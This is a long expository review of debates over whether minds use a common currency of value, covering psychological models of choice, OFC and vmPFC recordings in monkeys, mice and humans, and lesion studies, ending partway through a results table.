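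Here π is that action's current probability and α sets the speed of learning. Sripada illustrates the method with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose all the weights start at 0, so each move has a probability of one third, and α is 0.3. The agent plays rock and wins, for a reward of 1. Rock's weight rises by 0.2 and the other two each fall by 0.1, which makes the probabilities about 40%, 30% and 30%. The agent plays rock again and loses, for a reward of −1, and its probability drops to about 34%.

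In rock-paper-scissors, the best policy against an opponent who exploits every pattern is to play each move a third of the time. This policy is the same whether a game is worth $1 or $100, so an agent that has learned it has no record of what winning is worth.

Hayden and Niv give an example with four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A policy learner may end up always taking the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. Those weights no longer show that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

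They cite two experiments that suggest people learn like this. In 2011 Li and Daw had people choose between two options and showed them the outcomes of both. People adjusted their leanings towards the two options in opposite directions, as if learning which to pick rather than what each was worth. In 2015 Palminteri and colleagues taught people which of two options won more often, and which of another two lost less often. They then had people choose between the option that won less often and the one that lost less often. People tended to pick the second, which they had learned to favour over a worse option.

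That is a bad mistake for anyone who values options on a single scale, where a chance of winning ranks above a chance of losing. But someone who stored how good each option was relative to its partner would also make it, so the result doesn't show that people stored no values. It does count against a single absolute scale in that task.

Animal evidence is also suggestive. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compared two models of how nine mice learned to collect a reward more efficiently. A policy-learning model fitted the data better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable settings. However, the mice were refining when and how to move, which is very different from choosing between food and rest.

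A policy of this kind can't be all that animals have, either. The moderately trained rats pressed less for spoiled food before any new reward could have changed the policy's weights. Something in them still connects pressing with the food, and the food with how much they want it.

### Better for what purpose?

Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown, psychologists at the University of Warwick, reject a common currency for a different reason. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), they argue that people can compare options only with respect to some "covering value", the purpose or standard that matters at the time.

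Walasek and Brown's main example is a university choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index of 62, meaning that at least 62 of her papers have 62 or more citations each, and an average teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The first is the better researcher and the second is the better teacher. In their view, there is no fact about who is better overall, because no common scale exists for comparing 22 points of h-index with 3 points of teaching.

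Trade-offs still make sense under one covering value, such as teaching ability. Suppose that each standard deviation of extraversion makes someone 0.7 standard deviations better at teaching, and each standard deviation of conscientiousness adds 0.4. A candidate who gains one standard deviation of extraversion and loses one of conscientiousness becomes 0.3 standard deviations better at teaching. The weights would be different for research, and nothing converts one set into the other.

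A person's preference can reverse without inconsistency when the covering value changes. Someone who is thirsty may choose a sorbet over a bag of fries, then choose the fries when she is hungry instead. The choice becomes difficult when two or more covering values apply at once, as when the university wants both good research and good teaching.

Without a common scale, Walasek and Brown argue, it is pointless to record how far one candidate beats another on each covering value, since the sizes of the gaps can't be combined. A ranking is enough. But rankings cause trouble of their own, as their example of three apartments shows:

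| | Location | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | best | worst | middle |
| Apartment 2 | middle | best | worst |
| Apartment 3 | worst | middle | best |

Apartment 1 beats Apartment 2 on location and size. Apartment 2 beats Apartment 3 on location and rent. Apartment 3 beats Apartment 1 on rent and size. A person who prefers whichever apartment is better on most features can't find a best one, because each apartment loses to one of the others.

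This is an old puzzle about elections, with features in place of voters. In the 20th century, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always produce a consistent overall order while also meeting these conditions:

- it works for every possible set of rankings
- if one option ranks higher on every feature, it comes out ahead
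- the order of any two options doesn't depend on a third
- no single feature settles everything

Walasek and Brown give an example that breaks the third condition. They rank three apartments on seven features, and Apartment 1 has the best average rank. When Apartment 2 is no longer available, Apartment 3 beats Apartment 1 on four of the features, so the person's choice switches from Apartment 1 to Apartment 3.

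They conclude that a mind without a common currency will inevitably make inconsistent choices, much like those people make in experiments. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. A university that always hired the better researcher, and considered teaching only to break ties, would choose consistently and violate only the last condition. So a mind can be consistent without a common currency if it puts its covering values in a strict order. The priority heuristic leads to circular choices because it skips a feature when the difference is small.

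The inconsistencies could also have other causes, and Walasek and Brown accept that it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist. One inconsistency they point out is that how much people pay for pain relief depends heavily on how much money they have available, which would be odd if pain and money had a fixed rate of exchange. But if each extra dollar matters less to people the more they have, a person with a common scale of value would also pay more when she had more to spend.

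Walasek and Brown discuss the objection that some trade-offs are very easy. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would not hesitate to accept a treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000. They reply that a rule without trade-offs, such as a cut-off for acceptable risk, could produce the same decision. Varying the danger of the infection would show which she is using. The miscarriage risk she accepts should rise smoothly as the infection gets worse if she weighs the two dangers against each other, but stay the same if she uses a fixed cut-off.

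### How a similar rival changes the choice

The options on offer can shift real people's choices, as they do in the apartment example. Sripada illustrates one such shift, the similarity effect, with job candidates. A has a very good personality but a weak work ethic, B is the reverse, and people choose each about half the time. Then people are also offered S, who is much like A but has a slightly better personality and a slightly worse work ethic. S takes about half of A's support but almost none of B's.

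If each candidate had a fixed value that people read with random error, as in the Boltzmann formula, three candidates of equal value would each win a third of the time, and S would take as much from B as from A. The real pattern is closer to 25% for A, 25% for S and 50% for B. If A was slightly ahead of B before S was added, this pattern violates independence from irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option never changes which of two others a person is more likely to choose. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, note that the principle also implies a form of transitivity, so people who usually choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X must violate it too.

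Multi-attribute decision field theory, an evidence accumulation model, explains the similarity effect by shifts in attention. In the model, a person attends to one feature at a time, at random, and compares the options on that feature. Each option's running total then changes by its advantage or disadvantage, plus noise. The full model also includes decay and competition between options, which the example below leaves out.

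Let A score 8 for personality and 3 for work ethic, S score 8.2 and 2.8, and B score 3 and 8. If an option's advantage is its score minus the average score of the other two, the totals change like this:

| Feature in mind | A | S | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | +2.4 | +2.7 | −5.1 |
| Work ethic | −2.4 | −2.7 | +5.1 |

When the person has paid more attention to work ethic, B alone is ahead. When they have paid more attention to personality, A and S are both ahead, and the choice between them depends largely on noise. If each feature is equally likely to have had more attention by the time the person decides, they choose B about half the time, and the remaining choices are split between A and S.

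Walasek and Brown think effects like this are hard to reconcile with a common currency, because a currency would fix the trade-off between features. They predict that the effects would disappear if the experimenter told people which feature mattered, for instance, to choose a phone by its battery life. But this experiment would not distinguish their account from decision field theory, which makes the same prediction, since a person who attended only to work ethic would pick B.

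In *Local Choices*, Vlaev (2018) takes a position between them. He argues that people's choices are often consistent within one context but not across contexts. Because people can attend to only about one feature at a time, they never settle on stable trade-offs.

### Sripada's defence

Sripada accepts much of this evidence but thinks it refutes only the simplest version of the common currency view, in which people calculate the value of every option whenever they choose. He relaxes that version in three ways.

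He responds to the policy-learning argument that the currency is needed during learning. In rock-paper-scissors, the amount the agent's weights changed depended on the reward, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An agent that learned about food and safety in this way would need rewards for both on one scale. Otherwise, nothing would determine which reward should change its weights more. Hayden and Niv largely grant this, but add that these rewards need not have the consistency that economists expect of value.

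Sripada also argues, less convincingly, that a learned policy conveys information about value because it picks out the actions that bring the most reward. By Sripada's own definition, a currency has to carry magnitudes, and the weights 0, 0, 1 and 0 show which action is best but not how good it is.

If the currency works only during learning, it is unlikely to be a component that someone could read out of a person at the moment of choice. Copying the finished policy would copy habits, which would fail wherever the layout was different. To reuse what the agent wants, someone would have to find whatever assigns the 1 and the −1, which can't be identified from the learned weights.

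His second reply concerns conflicts between different ways of deciding. Suppose Ana's planning system gives one option 12 units and another 4, while a habit she has learned favours the second. She can't compare 12 units with a habit, but she could still ask which system to trust, based on how accurate each has been, how fast it is and how much effort it takes. Sripada calls this meta-level value.

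He applies the same idea to heuristics. He concedes that a person following the priority heuristic doesn't compare overall values, but she may have picked that heuristic because it had served her well in similar situations. In 2017 Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths proposed that people learn the value of each strategy, counting its accuracy in its favor and the time it takes against it. Their model did better than three simpler accounts of how people select strategies. Kool, Gershman and Cushman found that people planned more when more money was at stake, but only in tasks where planning improved their results. Someone who followed the rule "think harder when the stakes are high" would also have planned more in tasks where planning didn't help.

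These experiments are good evidence that people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits, but not that they have a common scale for the things they think about. An observer could learn from a table of how well each strategy works that Ana plans carefully when a lot is at stake, but not whether she would rather have soup or sunshine. Another decision-maker given this table would gain a way of managing decisions, but no wants.

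In his third reply, Sripada again distinguishes a formal utility function from a mechanism in the head. Economists can construct a utility function only if choices obey certain axioms, which the similarity effect violates. A mechanism can exist even when choices violate those axioms. In decision field theory, advantages in personality and work ethic add up to one running total, which serves as a currency, and the way attention feeds into that total makes choices inconsistent.

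This is his strongest reply, because the model predicts the direction of the effect instead of just allowing for it. But the total exists only for one decision and depends on who else has applied for the job. Hayden and Niv defined value as something an option has regardless of the alternatives, so by their definition the total isn't a value. The scores for each feature, and the share of attention each feature usually gets, might last from one decision to the next. In principle, someone could copy both and reproduce a person's choices, including the similarity effect.

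Even that copy would mix wants with other things. A score of 8 for personality combines a belief about the candidate with how much the chooser likes that sort of person. Attention also depends on what is noticeable. If A's application came with a charming photograph, personality might get more attention, and so more weight, even though the chooser's aims hadn't changed.

### What would prove the currency view wrong?

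Sripada argues that the common-currency view can be refuted, though it may seem otherwise because value could operate in so many places. He says the view rests on specific hypotheses about how people learn, compare options and select strategies, and would be false if enough of them failed. He also treats each area of psychology separately, so the view would be wrong in any area where people turned out to rely on ranks or fixed rules.

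Habits offer a fair test of Sripada's first reply. In the computational model described in *Habits without values*, a habit grows stronger just because a person repeats it. Researchers could have people practise two responses equally often while paying them ten times as much for one. If both became equally habitual, the way those habits formed would show no sign of a currency, and the reply would fail for those habits.

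The broad claim is harder to test than its parts. Showing that people don't compare values when they choose would not refute it, because values might have shaped their learning or their choice of strategy. Hayden and Niv's position is also hard to test. They allow that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, so evidence of a value calculation in one experiment doesn't refute them.

A more direct test would check whether people's exchange rates are consistent. Suppose Ana treats one hot meal as worth two and a half rests in the sun, and one rest as worth $4. If she has a single scale, she should treat a meal as worth about $10, even if she has never traded meals for money. Walasek and Brown would not expect the first two rates to determine the third, because each comparison brings a different covering value to mind. If the rates were consistent across many goods and many people, that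 would be difficult to explain without a common scale. If they weren't, Sripada could still say that attention had distorted each comparison, unless the experimenters had also controlled what people attended to.

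## Where in the brain are value signals found?

Neuroscientists use the exchange rates inferred from choices to work out how much each option is worth to the chooser, then look for brain activity that rises and falls with that value. Much of this work concerns two overlapping areas at the front of the brain. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) lies just above the eyes, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobe.

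### Monkeys choosing between juices

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. A monkey's choices show how much it values one juice relative to the other. Suppose it chooses one drop of grape juice over two drops of apple, chooses five drops of apple over one of grape, and picks each half the time when offered one drop of grape or three of apple. One drop of grape is then worth three drops of apple to this monkey. If a juice's value is proportional to its amount, researchers can express any offer in drops of apple juice.

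Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe the three kinds of neuron that these recordings revealed. Offer value cells follow the value of one particular juice on offer, whether or not the monkey takes it. Chosen value cells follow the value of whatever the monkey takes. Chosen juice cells respond only to which juice it takes. For the monkey in the example, they would track the following:

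| Offer | Monkey takes | Offer value cell for apple | Chosen value cell | Chosen juice cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape, 2 apple | grape | 2 | 3 | grape |
| 2 grape, 3 apple | grape | 3 | 6 | grape |
| 1 grape, 6 apple | apple | 6 | 6 | apple |

In the last two rows, the monkey takes different amounts of different juices, but it values each at six drops of apple juice, so a chosen value cell responds equally to both. A cell that tracked the volume of juice would respond three times as strongly in the last row. This is the strongest evidence from single cells for a common currency, because the exchange rate between the juices exists only in the monkey's preferences.

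The cells' activity did not depend on the side of the screen where a juice appeared or the direction the monkey had to move its eyes to get it, which suggests that the cells represent goods rather than actions. These cells seem to work differently in mice. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same three groups of cells, but they followed the option in a particular position instead of a particular juice.

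In later experiments with monkeys, OFC activity rose with the amount and probability of juice and fell with delay and effort. In an experiment by Watson and Platt, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and OFC neurons tracked the combined value of the juice and the picture. In rodents, however, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that separate groups of OFC cells respond to the amount of food and to the delay, which one would not expect if the cells represented value on a single scale.

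### A scale that stretches

If a cell represents the value of apple juice, its response should not depend on what else is on offer. In a second study, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that cells tracking the value of apple juice responded to that value in the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water. They called this property menu invariance. An animal that chose using such values could not prefer apple juice to grape juice, grape juice to water, and also water to apple juice.

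*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes how an offer value cell becomes less sensitive as the range of offers grows. Suppose a cell can raise its firing by up to 20 spikes per second. It adds 4 spikes per second for each drop when offers go up to 5 drops, but only 2 when they go up to 10. An increase of 8 spikes per second then means two drops in the first range and four in the second. The monkeys' preferences did not change with the range, so some later stage must correct for it. Reading a monkey's values from these cells would require the same correction.

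In 1999 Tremblay and Schultz reported that OFC neurons responded weakly to a reward when a better one was available in the same block of trials, and strongly when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think this looks more like a signal of relative preference, which the brain could produce only after comparing the options. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai instead attribute it to range adaptation, in which the neurons' scale of value adjusts to the range of values available, partly from trial to trial and fully after 10 to 20 trials. Menu invariance in the juice task supports their reading, although Hayden and Niv note that most studies have found responses that depend on the alternatives.

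According to Technology Networks' *Small brain area plays key role in making everyday decisions*, neurons that assign a value to grape juice in one choice may assign a value to kiwi punch in a later one. So if the monkey has a permanent value for grape juice, it is probably not stored in these cells. They seem to hold values for the current choice, and something else has to supply those values.

### Scans of people choosing

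Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany the activity of large numbers of neurons. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list scanning studies in which people traded money against food, other products, risk and delay, or weighed the chance of an electric shock against the number of shocks. In one study, people made hypothetical moral choices between saving more lives and having a better chance of success. All of these studies found activity related to subjective value in the medial or central OFC. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* reports that vmPFC activity tracks how much people bid for foods in an auction. Scans also show such activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that is important for learning from reward.

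Human brain scans usually show value signals nearer the midline than the cells that carry them in monkeys, in a region with different connections. Monkey brains might be laid out slightly differently, or the monkeys' long training might change the results. Scanners also pick up a weak or distorted signal from the central orbitofrontal cortex, so they may miss activity there.

A scan can show that food and money activate the same small patch of brain without showing that the same cells respond to both. Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, looked for a shared pattern of activity. They asked 14 people to bid for foods, small household goods and pairs of these items. The participants then chose between a fixed sum of money and either an item or a pair, in more than 900 trials each over three days of scanning. The researchers trained a computer program to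 predict bids for single items from patterns of brain activity. Using activity from several prefrontal areas, the program could also predict bids for pairs, and a program trained on pairs could predict bids for single items. In the vmPFC and OFC, prediction worked from single items to pairs but not reliably the other way round.

But vmPFC activity matched the bids better when Cross and colleagues measured each bid relative to others of its kind, single foods or pairs, than when they used one scale for both. The average bid was $3.34 for a single food (standard deviation $3.30) and $5.96 for a pair (standard deviation $4.44). A bid of $6 is therefore 0.8 standard deviations above average for a single food and almost exactly average for a pair. On this measure, the vmPFC should respond more to the single food, although the person would pay the same for either. Single foods and pairs appeared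 in random order, so the vmPFC must have adjusted its scale almost immediately. However, nobody had to choose between a single food and a pair, and the vmPFC might put both on one scale when a choice requires it.

The same study complicates Hayden and Niv's proposed test of whether the brain's responses to two small offers add up. People in the study bid less for a pair of items than the sum of their bids for each item alone. On average, they bid about $8.10 for a pair of items worth $5 each, so even a brain signal that followed subjective value perfectly would be smaller for the pair than the two separate responses added together. Researchers would have to measure how the chooser values combinations before testing how neurons respond to them.

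Recordings from single human neurons are rare because they require electrodes inside the brain. *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* (Gill, Omidbeigi and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from nine people who already had electrodes for epilepsy treatment. The patients chose between $10 later and a smaller sum at once. Activity before the decision helped predict the choice in 48 of 50 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), 51 of 68 in the amygdala and 51 of 75 in the hippocampus. Predictions from a typical OFC cell were right about 60% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing. Many cells' activity also differed between hard and easy choices. These results link human neurons in several regions to decisions, but predicting which option someone will take doesn't measure how much they value it.

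### How far value signals spread

Value signals also appear well outside the areas where researchers first looked. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024) reports that neurons in a monkey's taste cortex track the flavour, amount and subjective value of the juice it chooses. *Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus* reports that some activity in the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps direct the eyes, tracked the value of items a monkey did not choose, regardless of the other items on offer.

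The most systematic comparison comes from mice. In *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex*, Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues (2023) taught five mice two sets of three odours. In each set, one odour led to a reward every time, one half the time and one never. The researchers then recorded 5,332 neurons across prefrontal, motor and olfactory cortex and the striatum.

For each neuron that responded to odours, researchers compared 153 possible patterns of response. In one pattern, the neuron responded in proportion to the chance of reward, equally for both sets of odours. This pattern fitted best for 14% of the odour-responding neurons, compared with the less than 1% expected if neurons had no tendency towards any pattern. These "value cells" appeared in every region sampled, with slightly more in the prefrontal cortex, and a computer program could read value from their activity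 about equally well in each region.

The signal isn't confined to one place, but a value module wouldn't have to be either. The experiment gives no evidence about a common currency, because the odours differed only in the chance of reward and the mice never had to trade one good for another.

Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded on a much larger scale, with twelve laboratories gathering data from 139 mice and 279 brain areas. They counted 621,733 neurons, but some of these were signals that combined several cells, and 75,708 passed strict checks as single neurons. The mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. A correct turn brought water, and a mistake brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait.

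Responses to receiving and drinking the water were widespread, while responses to the image involved fewer neurons and regions. The map shows responses to reward rather than subjective value, because the experiment didn't vary how much a mouse wanted the water or compare water with another good. A neuron could have responded because the mouse was drinking, because it had succeeded, or because something good had happened. Since responses to reward were so widespread, finding them in one region shouldn't be taken as a sign that wants are located there, but the map can't show that a common scale of value exists throughout the brain.

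### When the same juice looks different to the brain

A context-free scale should represent four drops of juice the same way whatever rule the animal is following. Elston and Wallis (2025), in *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit*, tested this with two monkeys. Each trial began with a cue for state A or state B, and the monkeys then usually chose between two pictures. For example, a picture of a lollipop brought four drops of apple juice in state A and one in state B, while a picture of a postbox did the reverse. Two different pictures stood for each amount, which helped to separate value from appearance. The monkeys chose the better picture at least 93% of the time in both states.

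About 36% of the neurons in one monkey's orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) and 45% in the other's tracked value in at least one state, many of them in only one. How strongly an OFC neuron tracked value in state A did not predict how strongly it did so in state B. In hippocampal neurons, the two were correlated.

The difference also appears in the activity of the whole population. If each neuron's firing rate is one dimension of a space, the four amounts of juice lie roughly along a line. Switching states turned this line by an average of 34 degrees in the hippocampus and 77 degrees, close to a right angle, in the OFC. Measuring state B activity along the state A line would therefore capture about 83% of the spread between amounts in the hippocampus (the cosine of 34 degrees) but only 22% in the OFC. Computer programs trained to read value in one state did much worse in the other in both regions,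 so even the hippocampal code was not fully general.

The hippocampus appears to supply the state. Its neurons distinguished A from B when the cue appeared, while OFC neurons mostly did so later, when the monkeys had to choose. Between the cue and the choice, slow electrical rhythms in the two regions became synchronised, with the hippocampus leading. Elston and Wallis suggest that this selects which group of OFC neurons computes the values. The timing supports their account but doesn't prove it, and they allow that another part of the cortex might coordinate both regions.

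In the planning agent's terms, the cue changes what a picture leads to, as the notice on the canteen door did, but not how much the monkey wants juice. A separate value table would represent four drops identically in both states, and the OFC did not. This is strong evidence that OFC activity is not a value table that someone could read without knowing the situation. The evidence against any common scale is weaker, because the amounts kept the same order and similar spacing in both states. Rotating the line for one state was enough to match it to the other, so another part of the brain could translate between them.

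The juice experiments may have found menu invariance because, as Elston and Wallis point out, apple juice stays the same whatever the alternative is. In their own task, the same picture had conflicting meanings, and the monkeys had to distinguish the two states. The OFC may use one code for value until a conflict like this makes a second one necessary.

### Telling value from the things that go with it

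A valuable option attracts attention, makes an animal move faster and leads to more licking. Brain activity that reflects any of these effects will correlate with value, so researchers look for situations in which value and these effects do not change together.

Importance, which neuroscientists call salience, is one such confound, because people notice very bad outcomes as well as very good ones. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* describes an fMRI study in which people rated how pleasant they found cues for rewards and punishments. The researchers used the rating to measure value and its squared distance from the neutral point, 5, to measure salience. Cues rated 2 and 8 therefore have different values but the same salience, 9. After accounting for salience, the researchers still found value signals in the OFC and part of the parietal cortex, towards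 the back of the brain.

*Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation* reports recordings from 349 OFC neurons in monkeys that had to attend to one of two pictures and watch for a change in its brightness. Activity elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex confirmed where the monkeys were attending. The OFC neurons mainly followed the picture linked to the larger reward, wherever it was. So where a monkey attends does not explain the value signal, although a large reward might still attract other kinds of attention.

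Movement is harder to separate from value, since a mouse that expects a reward starts to lick. Ottenheimer and colleagues predicted each neuron's activity from odours, licks and rewards together, then left out one of the three. They counted a neuron as responding to the missing factor if leaving it out left at least a further 2% of the variation in the neuron's activity unexplained. By this measure, 24% of neurons responded to odours alone, 11% to licks alone and 16% to both. Vigour, or how hard an animal works, is a related problem. *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation* found that some striatal neurons followed value and others followed motivation. A brain scan would mix the signals from these two groups, and human scans of this region do show a blend of value and salience.

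Neurons that respond to the identity of a good can also seem to respond to its value. In *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, 65% of OFC neurons in one monkey and 54% in another distinguished between juices. Hayden and Niv argue that a few such cells will resemble value cells by chance. A neuron's responses to three juices can fall in six possible orders, two of which match the order of the juices' values, either rising or falling. If neurons responded differently to each juice at random, a third of them would therefore seem to follow value. Studies can reduce this risk by using more goods or, like Ottenheimer's, by giving different odours the same value.

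Changing how much an animal wants the same juice is a better control for the juice's identity. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, gave monkeys choices between pairs of drinks. As the monkeys drank, they lost interest in some drinks faster than others, and OFC responses fell to match, which would not have happened if those responses encoded only the drink's identity.

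Each of these controls rules out some alternative explanations, but none rules out all of them. Ottenheimer and colleagues accept that their widespread value signal might partly reflect arousal, uncertainty or vigour. Preference itself may also be a confound. Hayden and Niv cite a 2020 study in which OFC activity changed after researchers shifted people's preferences by methods that should not have changed the value of the goods.

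### Does the OFC hold a map of the task?

Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, traces how some neuroscientists moved in the early 2010s from the theory that the OFC represents values to a rival theory that it represents the structure of a task. That structure consists of the possible situations, or states, and how actions lead from one to another. In Barack's example, a person standing at a kerb stays in the same state if she waits. If she crosses, she may reach the other side or, with a probability of 0.4, end up in hospital.

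States are most useful when a person can't see everything that matters. Schuck and colleagues scanned people who saw a face and a house superimposed and judged whether one of them was young or old. A change in age was the signal to switch from faces to houses or back, so participants had to remember things no longer on the screen, such as the previous category. Activity in the medial OFC reflected all the hidden features the researchers tested. OFC neurons in monkeys also signal which rule is in force, even though a rule has no particular reward value.

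Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, add that animals can make simple choices without the OFC when they have already experienced the values directly. They think the region represents structure so that the brain can predict outcomes, and that value is only one of those outcomes. But other regions, including the hippocampus, also represent task states, and Barack reports that monkeys with extensive OFC damage can still keep track of hidden strategies. The recordings by Elston and Wallis also fit poorly with a strict version of the theory, because the OFC carried little information about the state until the monkeys had options to evaluate.

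Supporters of the value theory can explain some of the contrary evidence. In one experiment, monkeys looked at the same target as before or at the other one, depending on the rule, and OFC activity reflected which target they had picked. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai interpret this activity as representing the identity of the chosen good, much like the activity of chosen juice cells. This is possible, but if a spot on a screen counts as a good, the value theory becomes hard to distinguish from the theory that OFC represents task states.

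The two theories have also moved closer together. Task-state theorists treat value as part of a state, and Knudsen and Wallis proposed that the OFC sets or updates the values of states that other regions represent. On this view, the OFC links wants to the world model, but the value attached to a state could still change without changing the rest of the model. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, found that OFC activity represents value, choice and expected outcome along separate dimensions. Different kinds of information can therefore remain distinguishable within one region, so the presence of a task map in the OFC does not by itself rule out separately stored wants there.

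### Which value does a signal follow?

*Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "subjective value" for three quantities. For the hungry planning agent, these are the value of an outcome (10 for a meal), the value of an option (8 for turning left) and the difference between options that determines the choice (4.4 in favour of left). All three usually rise and fall together, so brain activity that tracks one will correlate with the others.

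Only the 10 belongs to a value module, because the other two figures already include beliefs about the canteen and the weather. Many recorded brain signals are like those two figures. The activity of Ottenheimer's value cells follows the chance of getting a reward when the reward itself stays the same, so it corresponds to the 8. When monkeys see two options in turn, activity in several value-related regions follows the value of the first option until the second appears, and then follows the difference between their values, like the 4.4.

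An activity pattern that corresponded to the 10 would change when the animal was full and stay the same when only its beliefs changed. The OFC meets the first condition in the satiety experiment, but it does poorly on the second in Elston and Wallis's experiment, where a cue that changed only the meaning of the pictures also changed the code for a given amount of juice.

Value-like signals can arise even in a system that never calculates an overall value. Hayden and Niv give the example of honeybees looking for a new hive. Potential sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size, wind and safety from predators. Each scout roughly checks only three or four of these, then signals to the others how good the site seemed. Good sites attract more scouts, who recruit still more, until the swarm chooses one site. An observer would find that the scouts' signals correlated with the quality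 of the sites, although no bee had calculated a site's overall quality and the swarm had no list of values to consult.

Even if brain activity followed the 10 perfectly, it could be a copy of a figure stored or calculated elsewhere in the brain. To find out whether choices depend on that activity, researchers have to disturb it and see whether preferences change.

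## What happens to preferences when value regions are damaged or disturbed?

If the mind keeps its wants in a separate component, damage to that component should change or erase what a person wants but spare their knowledge and reasoning. Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when damage impairs one ability but not another, and they have long used dissociations to look for separate components of the mind.

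In the lunchtime example, the planning agent's value table can fail in several ways. Erasing the table leaves the agent with no reason to go anywhere. Swapping the values of a meal and a rest makes it go to the park as reliably as it used to go to the canteen. If random noise is added each time the planner reads the values, the agent still usually picks the canteen but changes its mind more often. So researchers need to know how a patient's preferences have changed, as well as whether they have.

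A patient who chooses badly but still recalls facts is weak evidence for a separate part, because choosing well may be harder than recalling facts and so suffer first from any injury. A double dissociation would rule this out, but it requires another patient, with damage somewhere else, who has lost the knowledge and kept the preferences. Patients with hippocampal damage have trouble remembering events, but they also choose less consistently between candy bars, so they don't clearly fit.

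### Damage low in the frontal lobe

Two famous patients drew attention to the vmPFC. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reviews their cases and later group studies. Phineas Gage, a 19th-century railway foreman, survived an accident that damaged the front of his brain. An early account says his memory was perfect, but he would not accept $1,000 for a few pebbles from a river bed. The other patient, known as EVR, could spend hours deciding where to eat. He compared restaurants' menus, seating plans and management, and drove to each one to see how busy it was, but still could not choose. He also put all his savings into a business with a man his family and friends distrusted, and went bankrupt.

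Both men seemed to keep their basic intellectual abilities, so their cases look like the loss of a value module. But EVR's trouble choosing restaurants could also have come from a fault in comparing options, since he evidently still cared about the food and the atmosphere.

Studies of larger groups have found milder and less consistent effects. In a gambling task, patients with vmPFC damage rated their winnings as pleasant, much as other people do. Combat veterans with damage on both sides of the vmPFC showed no greater loss of pleasure than other veterans with brain injuries or healthy people, although another study found that vmPFC patients reported less happiness. Some studies found that patients became less willing to wait for a larger reward, and others found no change. Results on risk are just as mixed. Patients with vmPFC damage work slightly less vigorously for rewards, but damage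 deeper in the brain, to the ventral striatum and neighbouring pallidum, eliminates the effect of reward size on effort.

None of this looks as if a stored table of values had been erased. However, several studies had reported that patients preferred A to B, B to C, and yet C to A. If they did so reliably, they could not have been following any single order of preference.

### Changeable choices that still follow an order

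Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tested whether patients really have circular preferences. They compared 13 people with damage to the vmPFC or OFC, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe, and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. Everyone chose between pairs of artworks, pairs of chocolate bars and pairs of gambles. To make the choices hard, the researchers picked artworks and chocolate bars that people tend to like about equally, and gambles with equal average payouts.

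Earlier studies had counted how often people chose in circles. The trouble is that a person with a perfectly orderly preference will also do this now and then if she sometimes changes her mind. Suppose Ana likes A best, then B, then C, and each of her choices follows this order with probability p. If she makes each of the three choices once, the chance that they form a circle is

p² × (1 − p) + (1 − p)² × p = p × (1 − p)

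She chooses in a circle 9% of the time when p is 0.9 and 21% of the time when p is 0.7, although her order of preference is the same in both cases. A higher count of circular choices may therefore mean only that someone's choices vary more.

To separate the two, Yu and colleagues had people make the same choices many times. Each category had five items, which gives ten pairs, and each pair came up 15 times, usually over two sessions about a week apart. The researchers then tested a model in which every choice follows some consistent order, but the order can differ from one choice to the next. For any three items, the model requires that

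P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Someone who picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 60% of the time passes the test, since 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.8. Someone whose preferences reliably form a circle might pick A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only 10% of the time, which gives 1.7 and fails. With five items, only about 5% of all possible patterns of choice pass the test.

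Yu and colleagues also repeated the older way of counting choices that form cycles, using a separate set of 10 or 11 items in each category and showing every pair once. They counted a choice as part of a cycle if it went against the person's overall ranking of the items.

| Group | Failed tests of transitivity | Choices counted as cyclical | Noise in the decision process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 0 of 39 | 9.9% | 0.12 |
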